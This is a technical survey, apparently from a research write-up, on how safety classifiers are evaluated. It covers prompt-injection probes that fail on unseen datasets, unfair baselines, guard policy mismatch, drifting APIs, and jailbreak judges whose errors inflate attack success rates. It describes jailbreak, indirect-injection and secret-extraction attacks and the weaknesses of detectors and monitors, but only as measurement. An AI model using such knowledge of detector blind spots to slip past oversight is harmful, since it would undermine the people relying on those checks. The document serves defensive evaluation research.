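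| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last gap should be about 16.9 points, going by the two AUROCs next to it.)

Most of these differences did not show up in cross-validation, where the two Qwen probes scored 0.998, as good as the others. When InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in the outputs of agents' tools, was left out of the training data, one of the Qwen probes caught none of its attacks, while the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of them.

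Fomin's explanation is that a probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so for these eleven the dataset alone determines the label. The dataset is also easy to recognise. A simple classifier trained to do so was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% using a processed version of them.

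A program could score each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset, without using the prompt's text. Given the datasets' published sizes and labels, its AUROC would be about 0.974, counting ties as half. That is higher than the probe's 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets.

Single-class datasets can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Five of the datasets contain a real mixture of malicious and benign prompts, so knowing a prompt's source helps much less. Accuracy on these five was still 12.5 points lower on average when the classifier had not trained on the dataset being tested.

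### Dataset shortcuts and the fixes that failed

Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its usefulness depends on a particular dataset being in the training data. To find shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. If $w_j$ is the weight that the classifier gives to feature $j$, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after retraining without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

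$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were for Gemma. For Llama, the share rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

Some shortcuts, such as the layout of an e-mail, mark a source. Others are harder to spot because they look like real signs of an attack. One feature was much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, but it lost 97% of its weight when one dataset was left out.

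Deleting the 14 shortcuts barely changed the results, because other features carried much of the same information. For this reason Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven attempts to close it also failed:

| Attempted fix | Change in leave-one-dataset-out results, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
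| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcuts for Gemma | +0.7 |

Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the loss of 1.75 points in the second row means that the directions that identify a dataset also help to identify attacks. Accuracy changed much more on some datasets than on average, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in e-mails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin tried only a limited range of settings, so a better-tuned version of one of these methods might still work.

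### Whether leaving out a whole dataset is too harsh

Leave-one-dataset-out testing could be too pessimistic, because a company rarely installs a detector on text that is unlike anything in its training data. For example, the probe flagged 0.8% of the Enron e-mails, which are all benign, when it had trained on other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% when it had not. Without Enron, most of the e-mail left in the training data contained attacks, so e-mail was correlated with attacks in that data. A company that wanted to protect an e-mail assistant would presumably include ordinary e-mail in the training data.

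Pooling the predictions may also widen the gap. A different classifier scores each left-out dataset, and the same score may not mean the same thing from each classifier. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A company could correct some of this by setting the threshold on its own data, but not all of it, because the AUROC within a single left-out dataset ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

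In other ways the test is too lenient. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plainly harmful requests, so when one is left out, the classifier can still learn from the other. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Fomin also found exact duplicates across datasets at a rate of 10.5%, all of them benign. The paper says that leave-one-dataset-out testing eliminates this leakage, but a copy of a left-out prompt can still be in the training data. Removing the duplicates would probably make the results a little worse, as Fomin also expects.

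A low score can be as misleading as a high one. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, split hate speech datasets to make the test as difficult as possible. They grouped posts by a language model's internal representations and put whole groups in the test set, as far as possible from the training data. On posts from Reddit, F1 for hate speech fell from about 82% with a random split to mostly between 0 and 25%. They describe such results as approximating the worst case, which few companies would want to use as their only basis for choosing a classifier.

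Cross-validation may be a fair guide to how a detector will perform in deployment if the company trains it on a labelled sample of its own traffic and that traffic doesn't change much. Leave-one-dataset-out results are a better guide if the company installs a detector that somebody else trained on public datasets. Even those results may overstate how well the detector will catch attacks, because Fomin's test uses fixed datasets, while real attackers can keep changing their prompts until one gets through.

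A company comparing finished classifiers can't retrain them with a dataset left out, but it can test them on new material. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *HateModerate*, which compared four hate speech detectors from Google, OpenAI, Facebook and the research group Cardiff NLP. Most of their examples came from existing datasets that the detectors might have trained on, so they tested the detectors only on newly created data. Overlap is easier to avoid when developers publish a list of their training data.

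## Baselines that flatter a new classifier

Papers on new classifiers usually report the new classifier's score next to the scores of existing ones, and the gap persuades readers. Testing a weak version of an existing classifier widens that gap just as improving the new one does. This can happen unintentionally, because developers know their own method well and often run other methods with default settings.

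### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison scores every classifier on the same items. Harsh and colleagues left out any item on which a guard returned an error, so their fourteen guards may not have been scored on exactly the same items. If a guard returns errors on long or strange prompts, leaving those prompts out makes its test easier.

The classifiers also need the same definition of harm, and the baseline deserves as much tuning as the newcomer. Finally, their thresholds should give the same false positive rate. Suppose a new detector catches 80% of attacks and flags 7% of benign prompts, while an old one catches 50% and flags 0.5%. Either could be the better detector, because the old one would catch more at a lower threshold. Researchers can settle this by choosing a false positive rate $f$, finding the threshold $t(f)$ at which each classifier flags that share of the benign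 items, and comparing recall there:

$$\Delta(f) = r_{\text{new}}\big(t_{\text{new}}(f)\big) - r_{\text{old}}\big(t_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

If the old classifier outputs only yes or no, $f$ has to be the old classifier's false positive rate, and only the new classifier's threshold can be adjusted.

### Trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a rule that takes no skill, such as always answering "unsafe". That rule would have beaten all but one of the models in the original R-Judge test. Other trivial rules exploit quirks of the data. Fomin's collection of prompts contains 10,114 attempts to extract a password from a chatbot. All of them include the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which contains the password LIGHTHOUSE. A search for that system prompt would catch every attempt and presumably flag nothing benign. Two ready-made detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI,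 also caught 100% of these attempts. They may have detected the attacks themselves or merely reacted to the system prompt. Fomin's data can't show which, because no harmless conversation uses that system prompt.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, the AI texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space. A single feature of a language model's activations that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. Without that baseline, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would look respectable on this dataset, even though it would beat the punctuation feature by only 0.03.

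### Rivals left at their default settings

Fomin first compared a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with Prompt Guard 2 at their default thresholds. An appendix repeats the comparison with the probe's threshold raised to match Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate. The table shows the share of attacks each caught. The probe had not been trained on the dataset it was tested on.

| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 (flags 0.4% of benign prompts) | Probe, default threshold (flags 6.8%) | Probe, matched threshold (flags 0.4%) |
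|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

The probe leads on three of the four kinds of attack at default thresholds but on only one at matched thresholds. The paper still lists a lead over Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks "at matched benign FPR" among its contributions. The probe does lead Llama Guard on indirect attacks at a matched rate. When both flagged 3.0% of benign prompts, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and Llama Guard caught 27.4%.

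Even when classifiers are compared at the same false positive rate, that rate applies only to one mixture of benign text. Fomin's results for each dataset imply that Enron e-mails account for about 63% of the probe's false alarms at the default threshold. A company whose users never paste in e-mails could probably lower the threshold and catch more attacks at the same false positive rate.

When the baseline is a general language model, the setting that matters most may be its prompt. Fomin's main comparison asked Llama-3.1-8B to label each input safe or unsafe, with no further help. It caught 7.1% of indirect injections, against 64.9% for the probe at the same false positive rate of 4.4%. Fomin then tried other prompts on a smaller set of 10,054 items:

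| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, basic prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama, prompt that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama, prompt with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Naming the attack alone improved the baseline on both counts. With three examples in the baseline's prompt, the probe led by 22 points, compared with 58 in the main comparison, though some of that difference may come from the change of test items. The tuning was still far from equal, because the probe had been trained on tens of thousands of labelled prompts.

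Many users never change a detector's default settings, which is the best argument for testing rivals at those settings. Such a test is useful to a company that will install a detector and leave it alone, provided it includes false positive rates. But it can't show that one method detects attacks better than another. For example, a detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of harmful requests at its default threshold but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. That result could come from a bad detector or from a decent one with a badly chosen threshold.

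### Rivals built for another harm policy

Matching thresholds doesn't help if the classifiers are built to detect different things. This problem arose in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model. The model's rivals were mostly hosted services with fixed policies, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Llama Guard's policy covered illegal weapons, but Perspective had no such category. A polite request for help buying an illegal gun isn't toxic, so Perspective would be correct to let it through under its own policy, but this would count as an error under Llama Guard's.

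Inan and colleagues chose not to match categories across classifiers, because some had no counterpart and even categories that seem identical can cover different content. For the overall score, they credited a rival classifier with a detection if it flagged any category, even the wrong one. Perspective could therefore get credit for catching a gun request that happened to contain an insult.

"Llama Guard: LLM-based Input-Output Safeguard for Human-AI Conversations" tests Llama Guard and its rivals differently on single categories. Llama Guard reads its policy as part of the prompt, so it can be told to check for one category, such as guns, and the paper counts every other item, harmful or not, as a negative. The rivals couldn't be restricted in this way, so the paper removes the other harmful items from their tests.

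Removing prompts from other harm categories can greatly inflate a classifier's precision on one category. Llama Guard's labelled data contain 166 prompts about guns and illegal weapons, 6,603 about other harms and 7,228 safe ones. A classifier that flagged exactly the 6,769 harmful prompts but couldn't tell the categories apart would have 100% precision on guns with the other harmful prompts removed, but 2.5% (166 / 6,769) with them included. Inan and colleagues, who used this method, warn that it can make the competing classifiers look too good.

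Other choices favoured Llama Guard. It was trained on three quarters of the collection that supplied its own test set, with labels under the same policy. On public test sets, it received a description of each set's policy, which its rivals could not use. The published scores are not enough to determine how these advantages balance out. The ability to follow a new policy is useful to a company that has one, but it is different from detecting harm more accurately under a shared definition.

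Tests of hate speech detectors have often used Perspective as a baseline, although it scores toxicity, or rude language, which is different from hate speech. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that such a test only measures how closely toxicity matches the concept the benchmark labels. They cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Benchmarks that do measure toxicity can instead favor Perspective, because they usually took their labels from the annotation scheme behind its training data.

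Many guards still have a fixed policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) lists the Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen guards among them. Harsh and colleagues tested guards on a single list of eight categories, although the guards' own policies had between 4 and 23. Llama Guard caught 80.7% of the violent items but only 12.1% of the profanity. Its policy has no category for profanity, which probably explains the low profanity score better than their suggestion that it relies on matching keywords, since a keyword matcher should catch swearing easily.

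Newer guards let the operator supply the policy. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) comes with a default list of risks that operators can extend, narrow or replace, and *SingGuard* (2026) judges content by whichever rules are active. Testers can give such guards the policy behind the labels, which removes most of the mismatch. A guard trained on that policy still has an advantage, so some researchers test on policies the guard wasn't trained on. *UniGuard* (2026) tests on two benchmarks that attach a policy to each item, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, and its main training data contained no policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a guard on one of five policies and tests it on others.

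*SafePyramid* objects that some DynaBench rules, such as "Never use emojis", test whether a guard can follow instructions more than whether it can judge safety.

Evaluations of fixed-policy guards need to report results for each category, so that readers can ignore harms that a guard's policy doesn't cover. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which takes its labels from platforms' rules, reports such results. Under Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, a difference that an overall average would have hidden.

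### Rivals that change under the same name

Companies that host models update them, sometimes without changing the name. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, rebuilt a hate speech detector from an earlier paper that had named its model only as GPT-4. They ran it with three snapshots, or dated versions, of OpenAI models on the same tweets:

| Snapshot | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
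|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82.05% | 87.07% | 7.3% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41.03% | 95.52% | 1.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 61.54% | 88.07% | 5.0% |

(The false positive rates are not in the paper, but its figures fit a test set of 156 hateful and 260 other tweets.)

A new detector with 70% recall would do worse than the first snapshot and better than the other two. A careful author wouldn't call GPT-4.1 "GPT-4", but recall also halves between the two snapshots that are both called GPT-4. Gaps of 20 points or more are too large to be chance in a sample of 156 hateful tweets.

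The outputs suggest that the models apply different thresholds. One tweet insulted an unvaccinated person in crude terms. The oldest snapshot labeled it identity hate, while GPT-4.1 labeled it only toxic because it didn't incite violence or hatred. Both later snapshots also flagged fewer harmless tweets, so some of the lost recall is probably due to a stricter threshold rather than a weaker model. Evertz and colleagues think a more tailored prompt could recover much of it.

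Downloadable models don't change silently, but they circulate in compressed copies. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues tried to make models reveal a secret key. The attacks worked 19.4% of the time on one distributor's uncompressed copy of CodeLlama 7B and 63.3% of the time on its 8-bit version. With a second distributor's copies, the success rate showed no such jump at 8-bit, but it rose from 18.2% on the uncompressed copy to 69.5% on the 2-bit version. Researchers who use a downloaded model as a baseline therefore need to name the exact copy.

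Perspective also changed as Jigsaw retrained it, and Jigsaw told users that it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 prompts that Perspective had first scored in 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical. This is a fall of 46%, not the 49% that the paper gives and Hartmann and colleagues repeat.

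Researchers who try to make language models less toxic often measure the output with Perspective and copy their baselines' scores from older papers. If Perspective has become more lenient since then, only the new method's score benefits, which makes the method look better against the baselines than it should. UDDIA, published only months before the rescoring, had used copied baselines. Rescoring lowered its toxicity score from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it compared less well with the rescored baselines than it had with the copied ones in the original paper. In HELM, a public ranking of 37 language models, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd on the main toxicity measure when the same text was rescored.

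Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all the texts they compare and to record the date. For rankings that add models over time, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set with each addition. If the control scores change, the older entries need rescoring too.

That advice will soon be useless for Perspective, which will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues found 83 papers that evaluate it as a baseline. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with a late version of Perspective, but only on those texts. They note that OpenAI's moderation service carries the same risk because the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" may change.

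### Sparse autoencoder probes and linear probes

Some researchers build probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Fomin used to look for dataset shortcuts. Such a probe might need fewer examples than a plain linear probe, since a concept like "asks for a weapon" could be a single feature instead of a pattern spread over thousands of numbers. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that such probes did slightly better on one dataset.

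Kantamneni and colleagues looked for that advantage on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they trained five ordinary kinds of probe, including logistic regression, picked the best on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. Then they added sparse autoencoder probes to the pool and repeated the procedure to see whether the results improved. On average they did not, whether training examples were plentiful, scarce or mostly from one class. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the new probes also did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

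The Anthropic result had come from probes that read the whole text, whereas these read only the last token. So Kantamneni and colleagues tried whole-text probes too, taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. The share of datasets on which sparse autoencoder probes won depended heavily on the baseline:

| Sparse autoencoder probe reads | Baseline reads | Sparse autoencoder probe wins |
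|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whole text or last token | Whole text or last token | 8.7% |

The middle row looks like evidence for sparse autoencoders, but much of the gain came from reading more text. Anthropic's researchers had let their baseline read the whole text as well, by taking the highest value of each raw activation. That treated both methods identically but not equally well. A high value of a feature suggests that its concept appeared somewhere, while a high value of one raw activation means little by itself. The stronger baseline learns which tokens to read. With $x_t$ for the activations at token $t$, its score is

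$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Training sets $q$, which decides how much each token counts, and $v$, which decides what counts as evidence.

The three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60 for this experiment. The counts are small either way, so the exact win rates deserve less weight than the average results on all 113 datasets.

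*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post by the paper's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describes several early successes that vanished in this way. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and on some noisy datasets the new probes seemed to win, but only while the researchers were picking the best method by its test score.

One reader objected that the study used the same layer for every task, chosen because the baselines did best there. If a concept isn't a clean feature at that layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues, while a probe limited to a few features can't. Someone replying under the post conceded that this favours ordinary probes somewhat but doubted that it made a big difference. The same reader argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might fail this test and still be valuable for discovering concepts nobody thought to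 look for. That is a fair defence of using sparse autoencoders for discovery, but not of using them in a safety classifier.

Another group found that sparse autoencoder probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but its baselines used only a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that further tuning might help the sparse autoencoder probes, but argue that the baselines should then get as much tuning.

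Linear probes mostly did better than sparse autoencoders in two tests on harmful prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Fomin's plain probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.912 on left-out datasets, against 0.838 for the sparse autoencoder version. But on Gemma-3-27B, the sparse autoencoder version did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% against 68.3%. Those accuracies depend on a threshold of 0.5, and Fomin also reports an AUROC of 0.920 for Gemma, which doesn't. If that figure belongs to the plain probe, as the 0.912 for Llama does, the probe ranked prompts well and may have done worse mainly because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for it.

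## Automated judges used as the answer key

The tests described so far mostly used fixed items that were labeled beforehand. Jailbreak tests can't do this because the chatbot writes a new answer to every prompt. Instead, an automated judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless after it is written. The judge is itself a safety classifier with its own recall and false positive rate, so the published attack success rate includes its mistakes.

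### From the judge's errors to the published rate

Let $\pi$ be the true share of harmful answers. The judge flags a share $r$ of these and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, so the share it flags overall is

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Papers publish $q$. It equals $\pi$ only if the judge makes no mistakes or if its false alarms happen to balance its misses.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published the error rates of their judge, a group of language models working in stages. (MLCommons is a consortium that runs AI benchmarks.) The judge labelled 16.4% of hazardous answers safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers. If a chatbot gave harmful answers 5% of the time, this judge would report

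$$0.836 \times 0.05 + 0.379 \times 0.95 = 40.2\%$$

and about nine in ten of the flagged answers would be harmless. A chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would score 37.9%.

Solving the first formula for $\pi$ gives a correction:

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen derived this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and show that the uncorrected rate is too high when $\pi$ is below $f/(f+1-r)$ and too low when $\pi$ is above it. For the MLCommons judge's error rates, this threshold is about 70%.

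The correction needs human labels to estimate $r$ and $f$, and their uncertainty carries over. With $n$ judged answers in the test, and $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful answers labelled by people, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \pi^2\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r-f)^2}$$

The denominator is the square of the Youden index, so a weak judge makes the result very imprecise. With the MLCommons error rates, a true rate of 5%, and 400 human-labelled answers of each kind, the 95% margin would be about ten points either way, even with an unlimited number of judged answers. The corrected rate could come out anywhere from zero to 15%.

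The formula does not help when a judge flags nothing, because it then returns zero or a negative number regardless of the judge's recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, concludes that a reported rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without human labels. Human labels make a bound possible, but it may be loose. If people have measured a judge's recall at 20%, zero flags among 300 answers are still compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

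### Why the MLCommons rates cannot be corrected

The benchmark reports that chatbots gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain harmful prompts and 18.65% of jailbreak prompts. Both figures are below the 37.9% that the judge should report for a perfectly safe chatbot. Correcting them for the judge's error rates gives −59% and −42%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for the same formula, explains that a negative estimate is inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

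The judge's false positive rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark than on the answers used to measure it. As long as the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, $f$ can't exceed $q$, so $f$ was at most 18.65% on jailbreak prompts and 11.08% on plain ones.

Maple and colleagues measured the error rates on 859 human-labelled answers, which came from 15 original prompts, 10 attacks and 12 chatbots. The benchmark used 264 original prompts, 11 attacks and eight chatbots. The labelled set may have contained fewer outright refusals, which are easy to judge. The labels are also less certain than they could be, because only one person labelled each answer after the first 40. Nine people rated those 40, with a reliability of 0.88.

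The 40% in the worked example is therefore what those error rates imply, not a prediction of the benchmark's result for a chatbot with a true rate of 5%. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

### When shared error cancels

Maple and colleagues reply that the benchmark grades chatbots relative to each other, which absorbs part of the judge's error. It divides each chatbot's unsafe-response rate by that of a reference chatbot. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "very good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "good", from 1.5 to 3 "fair", and 3 or more "poor". ("Excellent" requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less.)

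Suppose the judge has the same $r$ and $f$ for chatbots A and B. Then

$$q_A - q_B = (r-f)(\pi_A - \pi_B), \qquad \frac{q_A}{q_B} = \frac{f + (r-f)\pi_A}{f + (r-f)\pi_B}$$

The judge's false positives cancel in the difference between the chatbots' measured unsafe rates. The difference shrinks but keeps its sign, so the chatbots stay in the right order. The ratio of the rates moves towards 1 because the false positives don't cancel there. The table shows both effects for a reference chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 5% and another chatbot with a rate of 20%, using a judge with 83.6% recall.

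| Judge's false positive rate | Reference chatbot's measured rate | Other chatbot's measured rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 4.0 | Poor |
| 10% | 13.7% | 24.7% | 1.8 | Fair |
| 37.9% | 40.2% | 47.0% | 1.2 | Good |

At a false positive rate of 37.9%, no chatbot could be graded "poor", because measured rates could only range from 37.9% to 83.6%, which made the highest possible rate only 2.2 times the lowest.

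The benchmark's other main result, the "resilience gap", is the difference between 18.65% and 11.08%, or 7.57 points. It would be more reliable if the judge made the same errors on prompts with and without jailbreaks, but Maple and colleagues say that answers to jailbreak prompts are harder to judge. If the true rate was low and didn't change, a rise of about eight points in the judge's false positive rate would be enough to produce the whole gap. Judge errors could also hide a real gap. Three of the eight chatbots seemed safer under attack than without it, possibly because the judge couldn't decode their answers.

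An automated judge can even rank models in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with exam questions that have known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points.

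The judge's Youden index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by this index, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates on that model's answers gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. A method that relies more on the human labels gave the correct direction but put the lead at about 15 points.

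Fiedler advises reporting each model's index, and the difference between the indexes, before trusting a comparison. The comparison can still be wrong when the indexes are similar. On mathematics questions, the indexes showed no clear difference and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

Error rates differ partly because judges share more mistakes with some models than with others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company or model family. MLCommons kept the models that make up its judge out of the chatbots it tested, which rules out the most obvious case, a model judging its own responses.

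### Judges compared with human labels

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five of the judges used the same underlying language model, so most of the differences among them come from their instructions and procedures. The harder set has 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 (22.1%) as successful jailbreaks. The table shows three of the judges, with counts calculated from Mu's published scores.

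| Judge | Successes caught | Failures flagged | Success rate it would report | Rate it would report if the true rate were 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 of 73 | 10 of 257 | 23.3% | 5.6% |
| StrongReject | 65 of 73 | 15 of 257 | 24.2% | 7.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 of 73 | 30 of 257 | 25.8% | 12.9% |

JailbreakBench's judge gets 48 answers wrong, counting 30 failed attacks as successes and missing 18 real successes. Because the misses offset most of the false successes, the attack success rate it reports is less than four points too high. A nearly correct overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate. If the true rate were 2%, there would be few successes to miss, so misses could offset few of the false successes.

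The two better judges break the decision into parts. JADES splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, while StrongReject first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES came first on both of Mu's test sets. It could have had an advantage on the other one, which its own developers built, but a rival's developers built this one.

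*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a much gloomier conclusion: judges are only slightly better than chance. Its researchers ran five attack methods on four chatbots, using 100 harmful requests. One judge screened all the answers, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged. Only 1,437 turned out to be harmful, about 22%. (The paper prints 78% for the harmful share and 22% for the harmless one. Those percentages are probably swapped, since it also says that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.)

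The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half harmful and half harmless. HarmBench's judge, a trained classifier, was right 45% of the time on one pairing of chatbot and attack, and 58% of the time on another. In Mu's study, the same classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of answers in the easier set.

The choice of answers probably explains much of this contrast. Every harmless answer in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was one that a screening judge had already mislabelled as harmful, and the sample had no obvious refusals. The study shows that judges do badly on the cases where a second opinion matters most, but its accuracy figures don't apply to the full set of answers in a typical jailbreak test. It also can't provide a false positive rate or recall for the screening judge, because people didn't rate any of the answers that judge had labelled harmless.

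The raters' definition of harm also differed from StrongReject's. They counted an answer as harmful if the chatbot tried to comply, even if its information was wrong, while the help must be specific and convincing under StrongReject's instructions.

An audit that samples equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures can make a judge look more accurate than it is. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests a guard for AI agents, reports 94% and 98% agreement between people and its two judges on such samples. In every disagreement, the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. Judged successes make up half of each sample, so 12% and 4% of them were false, and correcting for this would lower an attack success rate of 50% to 44% or 48%.

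Missed successes can matter just as much when a result depends on a cut-off. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts "universal" jailbreaks, which must succeed on more than 75% of requests in some area of misuse. Suppose a judge missed 20% of real successes and reported no false ones. A jailbreak that worked 93% of the time would then score about 74%, so it would not be counted.

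Judges sometimes refuse to rate an answer, perhaps because it is so harmful. This happened 240 times in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). Of the 197 refusals in one class of attack, 152 were for attacks that had succeeded. Counting refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by seven to nine points for most of the defences.

### How repeated attempts multiply false successes

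Many papers count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. If none of the answers is harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of $K$ answers is

$$1 - (1-f)^K$$

| Judge's false positive rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 3.9% (JADES on Mu's harder set) | 3.9% | 18.0% | 32.8% | 86.3% | 98.1% |
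| 37.9% (MLCommons) | 37.9% | 90.8% | 99.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. With all 10,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would record success on 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

Real errors are not independent. A judge tends to misjudge the same requests repeatedly, so false successes are concentrated on fewer requests than the formula predicts. But an attack that uses the judge's scores to choose its next attempt can converge on answers that the judge wrongly flags.

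Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. A search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 40, and a language model following StrongReject's instructions counted 25. In an informal check, one of the researchers counted about 21. Some of the answers with no refusal phrase were incoherent.

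The ranking of eight attack methods also changed depending on which of the same three ways of scoring was used. One method had a success rate of 96.0% across 150 cases when scored by the phrase search, the highest of the eight, and 2.7% when scored by the language model, the lowest. On one chatbot, 31 of the method's 50 selected answers only restated the request, which is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate the language model against independent human labels, so the 2.7% may also be wrong.

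Even with a single judge, the number of answers allowed per request affects the score. One method scored 32% with one answer per request, and another scored 64% with up to 25. With at most five answers each, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The second method also had to search differently under the new limit, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false successes by multiplying each method's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the method that makes thousands of attempts fell from first place to last. The correction follows from the definition of precision:

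$$q \times \text{precision} = r\pi$$

The product includes only the real successes that the judge caught, so it is lower than the true success rate if the judge missed any. The new ranking could still be wrong if the judge missed more successes for some methods than for others.

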